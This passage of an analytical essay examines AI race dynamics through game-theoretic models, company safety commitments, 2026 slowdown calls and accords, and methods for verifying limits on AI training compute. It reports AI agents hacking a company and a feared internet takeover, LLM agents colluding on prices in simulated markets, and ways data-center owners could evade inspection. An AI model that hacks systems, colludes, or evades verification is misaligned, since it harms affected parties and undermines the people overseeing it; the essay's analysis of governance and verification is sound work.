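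| Rounds before the rival reacts | Weight needed if T = 5 | Weight needed if T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Customers can punish a careless developer even if its rivals can't. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and a team that ignores safety is faster but may lose its sales if customers find out. If it works 1.5 times as fast as a careful team, it takes 60 percent of the market instead of half, so a chance of exposure above one in six outweighs that round's gain. This calculation leaves out the cost of safety and the prize for finishing the race, both of which make carelessness more attractive.

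### What a warning changes

Honest advice can change how much a rival expects to gain from racing, even though it doesn't make the rival more patient or trustworthy. Suppose the payoffs are those with the larger prize (T = 20, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), and racing carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster that lowers every rival's payoff by 100. These numbers are again only examples.

| What you and your rival do | Payoff if you ignore the danger | Payoff if the danger is the same however many race | Payoff if each racer adds a separate danger |
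|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| You race, your rival holds back | 20 | −4 | −4 |
| You hold back, your rival races | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Both race | 1 | −19.2 | −35.4 |

Once warned, a competitor has no reason to race against a rival who holds back, because holding back gives a payoff of 3 and racing gives −4. Against such a rival, holding back is better whenever the chance of disaster is above about 14 percent. A warning of a 5 percent chance also helps. Racing is still better in a single round, but the weight competitors must place on the future to sustain cooperation falls from 0.89 to about 0.61 if a second racer adds no danger.

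When a competitor's rival is racing, its best response depends on whether its own racing would add to the danger. If it would, the competitor should still hold back. If it wouldn't, the competitor is exposed to the disaster either way and might as well compete for the prize. In that second case, two well-informed rivals could both race, even though each would stop if it trusted the other to stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Truthful advice about the danger is not enough to solve it, because each side also needs a reason to believe the other will hold back.

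Advocates of racing tend to treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this on grounds of self-interest, arguing that a country may overestimate what it gains by winning and that racing makes its opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, a country that races because it expects its rival to race helps bring that about.

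A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh supports the idea that a serious enough warning can work. In the model, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race forever if that risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development in every version of the game, even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90 percent. Unsafe choices gave them more speed and a higher payoff. Nobody in the experiment could die, so the results may exaggerate how much real leaders would gamble. But they suggest that knowing about a large personal risk doesn't reliably stop people who are losing a race.

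### Racing to the Precipice

Shulman himself co-wrote the best-known model of rivals who understand the danger and race anyway, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), with Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

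A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team wins without one, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

The outcome depends on what the teams know about capabilities:

- If they know nothing, even about themselves, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/((n − 1)e + 1).
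- If everyone knows every capability, the winner's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team.

In each case, safety can't go above 1. The formulas give the following chances of disaster with two teams.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
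| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. When two teams know they are almost level, a small cut in safety can greatly improve either team's chance of winning. If enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 20 percent with a lead of 0.8 and 90 percent with a lead of 0.1. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. In the table, most of the increase can come from teams learning about themselves, and learning about the rival too sometimes lowers the risk.

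More teams can also raise the risk. If μ = 2, e = 1 and the teams know nothing, the risk is zero with two teams and 60 percent with five.

The harmful information here is about who is ahead. Every team already knows exactly how likely its own AI is to cause a disaster, and many still cut corners because they get only one chance to win. This complicates Shulman's later argument, because an AI adviser good enough to forecast a catastrophe could probably also estimate how far ahead a rival is, and leaders would want both.

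Secrecy is not a remedy, though. A team that doesn't know its position in a single race can't tell whether cutting safety would help it win, but if the race goes on for years, a team that can't see what its rival is doing can't punish it for speeding up. This is why hidden capabilities are a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### What companies did with their own commitments

The heads of the leading companies have known about the danger for years. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and they went on competing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. If he is right, we don't need competition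 to explain why nobody paused in 2023, but his argument doesn't explain how the companies later changed their safety rules.

In 2023 Anthropic promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It followed the policy in May 2025 by applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. But in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

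Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic added a similar clause in 2024, reasoning that it would add little to the danger by then. This is the case in the payoff table where a second racer adds no danger.

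These revisions are better evidence about incentives than any public statement, because the companies justified them by what rivals might do. Both companies were in effect offering to hold back if others did. Such an offer can support cooperation in a repeated game, but only if a company holds back first and the others can see it.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The Baltimore Star's *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked for a way for the leading companies to slow or pause together if the risks became too great. In September Amodei published his plan for "pacing the frontier", which means improving models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months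 a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

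*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. Altman also said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei wanted the government to waive antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate. In 2021, Andrew Critch had named antitrust law as one reason the boards in his hypothetical scenario could not reach a deal.

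The speed of the response suggests that rivals can agree in public soon after a frightening event. But they had other reasons to agree. Berkowitz points out that members of Congress were demanding action weeks before an election, and that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared the companies to slow down before the government acted. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know they wanted rules that favored them.

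In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, and for that reason doubts that the industry should police itself. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with a long lead has more room for safety precautions than one that is level with its rival. The leader's restraint therefore doesn't show what it would do if it were behind.

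On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside evaluator and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei said it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

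The accord gives competitors something they can check, if outside evaluators report what they find. It doesn't set a pace for development, and the only penalty for breaking it is damage to a signatory's reputation. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that in October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and that getting all the leading developers to agree on one looked difficult.

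On November 30, Anthropic went further on its own. It postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

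The postponement is evidence that a warned company will give something up before its rivals do. But the sacrifice was small, and no one yet knows whether Anthropic would repeat it after losing its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks a company can draw others into a "race to the top", for instance because recruits who choose Anthropic tell the firms they turned down which of its practices persuaded them.

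Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and so draws its rivals into the race, and that its standards are far too low to make this worthwhile. Anthropic can both speed up its rivals and lead them to adopt some of its practices. Rivals copy a practice when it helps them recruit or sell, but a long delay helps with neither.

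Any agreement on pace also needs a way to measure it. In December, Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had produced most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Companies that agreed only to limit computing power could therefore keep racing to improve their algorithms. A company could see its rivals pull ahead even if every signatory honored the limit, which would soon destroy the trust that an assurance game requires.

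### What governments have agreed

Amodei argues that American companies can slow down together only as far as their lead over China allows. If they slow down more than that, he writes, Chinese projects will move ahead and endanger national security. The repeated game among American companies is therefore part of a larger one between the United States and China. The companies might cooperate under a common government and still refuse to slow down for long, because no government has authority over both countries.

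The United States and China have made modest progress. Their officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, around a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline helps when neither side wants a disaster and each fears that the other will misread an accident, but it does not restrain a government that has decided to race.

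Allies have found it no easier to cooperate. At the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign a joint declaration that China signed.

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. They gave experts two more years to write a text. *The Science Diplomat* reported that governments have not settled whether the rules will be binding, and that the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Amodei thinks AI agents might become able to seize the internet in less than a tenth of the time diplomats took to decide to begin. The delay shows how slowly governments move when some of them expect to gain from a technology. It doesn't show that they would ignore a warning of extinction, since autonomous weapons mostly threaten other people's soldiers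 and civilians.

### Nuclear weapons or climate change

Shulman compares leaders who learn that an AI race would kill them with leaders who avoided nuclear war. The record supports him on the use of the weapons, since the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war. They also cooperated after a close call. Eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they agreed on a hotline, and two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

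Nuclear rivals have shown much less restraint in building weapons than in using them. The United States and the Soviet Union took almost ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis to sign their first limits on long-range missiles, and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986. Governments could survive that buildup because warheads in storage rarely kill anyone. A sufficiently capable and badly aligned AI could be dangerous before its owner chose to use it, so leaders would have to show restraint while building it, which the nuclear powers mostly failed to do.

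Nuclear restraint also depended on the victim's power to strike back, which removes most of the gain from attacking first. An AI race might end with a winner whom nobody could punish. Shulman's argument still holds if the race would kill the winner too, since the danger then comes from the technology itself, but it fails if leaders think they could win safely.

Climate change shows what happens when leaders accept a warning but each finds it costly to act. Governments signed a UN convention on climate change in 1992, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50 percent higher than in 1990. Suppose an emissions cut costs a country $1 and prevents $3 of damage worldwide, 15 percent of which would have fallen on that country. The country gets back only $0.45 for each $1 it spends, so an honest adviser would tell its leaders that the cut leaves the country worse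 off even though it benefits the world.

An AI catastrophe that kills everyone is different, because no leader would bear only a small share of the harm. But leaders may dispute how likely it is, and they have a motive to believe the lower estimates. Estimates already vary widely. One senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent, while Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. With the example payoffs, racing against a rival who holds back stops being worthwhile once the risk reaches about 14 percent, so this disagreement could decide whether a leader races. Aligned AI could help most with this disagreement. If rival governments consulted separate AI systems with good forecasting records and got similar answers, each government would find it harder to dismiss the danger.

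One participant in the 2021 discussion with Shulman thought it unrealistic that people would deploy transformative AI after many worsening accidents with dangerous systems. The Hugging Face attack, an accident of that kind, prompted Amodei's essay and, within weeks, a voluntary accord, but developers kept releasing new models.

Slow harms look more like climate change, since leaders may gain from them for decades. The danger may also come from whoever is least cautious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working toward artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Warnings would have to persuade every project that could succeed, or governments would have to stop those that ignored the warnings.

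In the a × s model, with a = 0.9 and s = 0.5, alignment is the better priority if k is above 0.44 and a and s are equally hard to raise. If s rises linearly with a, a k of 0.44 implies that rivals would handle structural problems only about 10 percent of the time without any aligned AI. Someone who concludes from nuclear history that leaders usually stop short of catastrophe should find 10 percent too low, because those leaders had only human advisers. A higher estimate weakens the case for putting alignment first. The case is stronger if people would cooperate once they understood the danger but will not understand it without help. That is more plausible for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, whose effects everyone had seen by the end of 1945.

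## What more work on governance, coordination and multi-agent safety could achieve

If rivals would stop racing as long as they trusted each other to stop, they need a way to check on each other. Much of the governance work that the structural premise favors is meant to provide one. How much another researcher or dollar would help depends on what is holding the work back, which differs between governance, coordination mechanisms and multi-agent research.

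### Checking a limit on AI training

Governments could agree to ban training models above a certain size, or releasing models before testing them. Most proposals for checking compliance start with hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks, which are to confirm that chips are being used as their owners declare and within the rules, and to confirm that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers.

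Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide it into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the agreement, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips outside it. They think the second task is manageable because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building. If that failed, governments could halt production.

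The first task is difficult because no owner wants a rival's inspectors to read its models or its customers' messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to avoid this problem. The device taps every cable between a data center and the outside world and computes a hash of each message, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the message. Nobody can work out the message from its hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the owner keeps the messages.

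Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner sends the matching messages to a secure facility. The facility reruns the computation and checks it against the owner's declaration without showing the inspectors the contents. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspectors check k records at random, they catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, they have a 96 percent chance of catching an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand, however much traffic the data center handles.

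An owner might hide results in the timing of messages or in unused fields. The device therefore evens out the timing and fills those fields with random numbers that both sides help generate. The owner can watch everything that goes to the inspectors, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other could have tampered with.

Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification for their device and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out of the building, but would not prevent the computation. It depends on guards to stop anyone from installing another cable. Rerunning AI computations exactly is also difficult, because the same model can give slightly different outputs each time.

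Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three use people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start these three with little preparation, but they might all miss a violation that involves only a few loyal employees. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress.

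*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections as deployable but labor-intensive, and inspectors cannot monitor a site between visits. The most demanding audits, which would include taking sample chips apart to look for tampering, are not yet feasible.

David (in Somerville) (2026) says in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that pausing AI training under a treaty now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He is not an expert, but Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the reliable fallback. Better verification tools would let data centers run permitted work during a pause. Verification research therefore makes an agreement harder to break and also lowers its cost to governments whose economies depend on those data centers.

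### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the third task, finding hidden chips, to fail first. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks too large for its building. In one test on satellite images, a classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and the equivalent of 100 fits into a 12-meter container.

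Records can account for most leading AI chips, but probably not all. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave around a million unaccounted for. They could not rule out that a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape detection.

Whether such a site matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10^24, 10^25 or, in two cases, 10^27 operations. The table below gives rough estimates of how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

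| Limit on training (operations) | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

If the limit on training compute is 10^27 operations, inspectors who can find any site above 10,000 chips are probably good enough, because a smaller site would take more than eight years to exceed it. But that limit is more than ten times what Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models, according to Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If the limit were low enough to affect those models, 10,000 hidden chips could exceed it within a year.

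Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same dangers. Eventually the limit would be too low for inspectors to enforce.

Rules on research or deployment are even harder to check, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that classifies what each monitored chip is doing. Users might disguise a forbidden task as a permitted one, much as people trick chatbots into ignoring their safeguards. Inspectors would also need to monitor virtually every relevant chip cluster to have high confidence in the method.

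Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the estimate of 10,000 chips depends on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a government that tried hard to hide its sites might conceal larger ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that some states would spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

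### How good the checking has to be

Inspectors do not need to find every violation at once. Take the repeated race again, with payoffs T for racing alone, R for both holding back and P for both racing, and a weight δ on the future. Suppose that inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheater in each round, and that once they do, both sides race forever. Holding back is then worthwhile if

d ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ) / (δ(R − P)).

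With R = 3 and P = 1, this gives the following minimum chances of detection per round.

| Payoff for cheating (T) | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 39% | 18% | 7% |
| 20 | 94% | 45% | 17% |

Rivals who care about the future and have little to gain from cheating can sustain an agreement even if inspectors usually miss violations. If the prize is 20 and the weight on the future is 0.9, inspectors have to catch almost every violation in the round it happens. For cases in the middle of the table, a modest improvement in detection could decide whether an agreement survives. In these cases, verification research would add the most to s, the chance that people handle structural problems well.

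The formula does not allow for false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. It also assumes that the victim can still respond. If a hidden project could produce a decisive advantage before anyone discovered it, detecting it afterwards would help little. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine what governments should do once they detect a violation, although the threat of a response is what makes detection useful.

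### Getting governments and companies to accept checks

Companies have accepted weaker checks first. The White House accord already commits six of them to internal controls and outside audits, but the one-page document includes no penalties, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, and to deal with standards for the controls and reviews by their boards in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

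These audits could show how much a company will let outsiders see, which verification engineers need to know. The agreements also lack penalties, but adding fines would not require new technology.

Governments can also practice verification through export controls. The United States restricts where companies may send advanced chips, so it already has a reason to know where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using these controls to test methods that a later treaty could adopt. One method measures how quickly a chip replies to trusted servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. The method is new, but it doesn't require anyone to enter the building where the chip is kept.

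China may not see a method that the United States develops to police exports to it as neutral. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore discuss how to do research that both countries would trust. They consider three approaches, based on human oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and say the methods vary in maturity. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the philosopher Toby Ord called verification the key obstacle to a US–China agreement but said people dismiss it too quickly. He expects that if AI progresses gradually, more capable systems will make the danger visible and skeptics more willing to agree.

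If he is right, governments may want verification tools at short notice. If there is a one-in-five chance that rival governments seriously try to limit AI in the next ten years, and having tested tools raises their chance of success from 20 to 50 percent, then preparing the tools adds six percentage points to the chance of a successful agreement. These numbers are only examples, but they illustrate why the work could be valuable even if a treaty is unlikely. But if governments never try, the tools achieve almost nothing, and someone who thinks the chance that they try is one in a hundred would value the same work at 0.3 points.

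Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can do harm. Inspectors might leak trade secrets, and a government able to monitor or shut down every large data center would have a new kind of power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Anyone worried about gradual disempowerment or coups should ask who would control the monitoring before funding it.

### Commitments, identities and negotiators

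Companies and their AI agents also need to make promises that others can check. Onni Aarne's talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes two existing technologies that help. Platform attestation lets outsiders verify that a chip is genuine and up to date. Confidential computing also lets them verify which code is running in a protected part of the chip.

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that players can cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma if they submit programs that can read each other's code. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting something else, because the other program would detect the difference and betray.

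Such a promise is much harder to make with today's AI. Attestation can prove which model a company is running, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a large model and work out how it will behave in a negotiation. An exact copy is easy to recognize, but two rival companies will seldom run the same model with the same instructions. Research on understanding single models would help, which is one way alignment work can make coordination easier. Attestation also cannot stop the owner from taking back control outside the protected part of the chip.

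A more basic problem with agents on the internet is that others often cannot tell who is responsible for them. Companies have built much of the infrastructure agents need to interact. Google released a protocol in April 2025 that lets agents from different companies find and message each other, and others have built ways for agents to pay. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined which of a working society's institutions the users of OpenClaw, a popular set of open tools for running agents, had built. Of 64 functions on a checklist drawn from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, such as settling disputes and enforcing rules, at most 12 were present, and the ecosystem had almost no active governance.

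The score depends on Ruan's yes-or-no judgments and on a theory that many sociologists reject because it assumes that societies tend to hold together. The pattern is more convincing than the score, because Ruan found it again in the work of dozens of independent teams building for agents. There is also evidence of harm. A breach at Moltbook, a social network for agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens, and attackers placed 1,184 malicious add-ons in the OpenClaw ecosystem. Ruan argues that now is a good time to design institutions, before habits become difficult to change.

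Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, explain why a company cannot manage multi-agent risks alone. If one organization runs every agent, it can change or stop any of them. If several organizations share a marketplace, each controls only its own agents and depends on common rules. On the open internet, no authority covers everyone, and the remaining controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action. They list standards for agent identity and tests for groups of agents among the controls that are missing.

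Identity standards help most when an agent's owner wants to avoid responsibility for what it does, and little when the owner is proud of it, as with a state's military system or a profitable company in Critch's Production Web. In those cases everybody may know who is responsible and still be unable to stop them. A donor concerned with extinction should therefore expect less from identity standards than a donor concerned with fraud.

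AI might also help people negotiate. In a 2024 study, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested an AI mediator in Britain. People wrote down their views on a political question, and the AI drafted a statement the group might share, then revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. But they were members of the public with nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas governments in an AI race would have to give something up and trust the other side to do the same. A better mediator could help them find a deal sooner, but they would still need a way to check that the other side was complying.

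Tom Davidson worries that an AI inspector might report a rival's secrets to its own government. The secure facility in Cankaya and colleagues' design suggests a partial answer. The inspecting system could work inside a building that both sides guard, and send out only its verdict. This would reduce the need for trust but not remove it, because each side would still have to satisfy itself that the system has no hidden instructions.

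### What multi-agent research has produced

Lewis Hammond and colleagues gave the field its most widely used map in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- Miscoordination, when agents share a goal but get in each other's way.
- Conflict, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion, when agents cooperate but people would rather they did not.

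They also name seven factors that make these failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, difficulty making commitments, new goals or abilities that emerge in a group, and security weaknesses that appear only when agents interact. Distinguishing these failures helps researchers because a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, better communication reduces miscoordination but makes it easier for sellers to fix prices. They do not say how likely each failure is or which could end in catastrophe.

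In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence may appear first in a network of specialized agents that hire and instruct each other, with no single system able to do everything. Testing each agent separately would then miss the network's general intelligence. They propose having the agents trade inside a controlled market, partly closed off from the real economy, with audits, reputations and human oversight. They end by calling for benchmarks, test environments and standards, so the paper is more a research agenda than a result.

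Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) respond in *Institutional AI* with a more specific mechanism called a governance graph, a public set of rules that software can apply. The graph sets out who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized and how evidence is recorded. In a market, for instance, a company that appears to be colluding might receive a warning and then a fine, but could return to good standing by following the rules. Pierucci and colleagues expect capable agents to find ways around instructions that conflict with their goals, so they want to make obeying the rules the most profitable choice.

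A companion paper tested this in a simulated market where companies choose how much to produce and can raise prices by jointly producing less. It ran 90 simulations under each set of rules, using six combinations of models. Severe collusion appeared in half of the runs without rules, and instructing the agents not to collude made no reliable difference. With the governance graph, severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent of runs.

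This is among the best evidence that multi-agent research can produce remedies as well as describe problems. It is limited, though, because the researchers built the market and the enforcer together, so no company could leave for a market with looser rules, hide evidence or lobby to weaken the penalties. In the version of the Production Web where strict countries lose business to lax ones, competition undermines the regulator. The experiment shows that a rule with penalties works much better than a request, but not how rivals would come to accept an enforcer.

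Trivedi and colleagues think the field is also stuck because of how developers train and test models. A benchmark stays the same whatever a model does, but people and other AI systems adapt. They imagine AI reservation systems that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. No fixed test would predict this, so they want test environments in which the other participants learn and respond.

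### How neglected the work is now

Critch's 2021 advice relied on almost nobody working on cooperation. Stephen McAleese added up the staff of AI safety organizations and estimated that technical work grew from about 300 people in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, while non-technical work, which includes governance, grew from about 100 to about 500. Both estimates predate the surge of public attention in the fall of 2026.

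If the same proportional growth in either group adds the same number of points, an extra person in the smaller group adds more, by the ratio of the groups' sizes. This gave non-technical work an advantage of 3 to 1 in 2022 but only 1.2 to 1 in 2025. In the a × s model with a = 0.9 and s = 0.5, a point of s is also worth 1.8 times as much as a point of a. Together, these give non-technical work an advantage of 5.4 to 1 in 2022 and about 2.2 to 1 in 2025. Anyone who thinks governance is between about 2.2 and 5.4 times as hard as technical work should have changed their advice between those years, even if they still accept the structural premise.

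The calculation is crude because some non-technical workers recruit and organize, and some technical research supports governance. Multi-agent work is even harder to count, since much of it happens in economics and computer science departments that do not call it safety research.

The available funding figures are older and harder to compare. Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, invited proposals for technical research in February 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the main charity for cooperation research and the publisher of Hammond and colleagues' report, started in 2021 with a commitment of $15 million, less than half that amount. Government funding for Bengio's LawZero, which concentrates on building safe individual systems, is larger than both combined.

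Multi-agent safety is no longer studied only by a few outsiders. Anthropic runs experiments on groups of agents, and four of the five authors on Trivedi's paper work at Google DeepMind. Reid and colleagues wrote their report for the Australian government, which paid for it. The second *International AI Safety Report*, backed by more than 30 countries, covers agents in much more depth than the first and warns about the risks of their interactions. Critch's claim is out of date if it means that companies and governments ignore the subject.

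His reasoning about incentives has held up better. Companies have built the parts that help agents do business, such as messages and payments, but Ruan found that enforcement and shared norms were mostly missing. Trivedi and colleagues still describe cooperation research as peripheral to how companies train their largest models. The neglected work is therefore the work that no single company profits from, including protecting people outside a deal and creating penalties that bind every competitor.

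Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the people building verification tools as "a small group of engineers". Most proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed pay more attention to monitoring known data centers than to finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the next researcher shouldn't automatically go to the neglected problem, because progress on detection may be harder to achieve. A low-cost demonstration of a device like Cankaya's could be more useful, even though more people already work on monitoring known data centers.

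### When the hard problem is among people

Shulman expected aligned AI systems to do the technical work on groups of agents later, and thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among people. Events since 2021 partly support him, because AI agents have become good at research whose results can be clearly scored, and work on groups of agents can be scored this way in a simulated market. An outside researcher who designs a better learning algorithm for cooperating agents may be doing work that an AI system will do for a few dollars next year.

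His doubt applies much less to verification. Building a device that proves what a data center did is an engineering task, but the device would resolve an uncertainty that keeps governments from agreeing. AI systems will probably speed up its design too, although they cannot shorten every other step. Manufacturers have to build the devices, owners have to install them, and each government's experts have to attack the system until they trust it. If a crisis made leaders willing to sign an agreement within weeks, they could use only what engineers had already tested.

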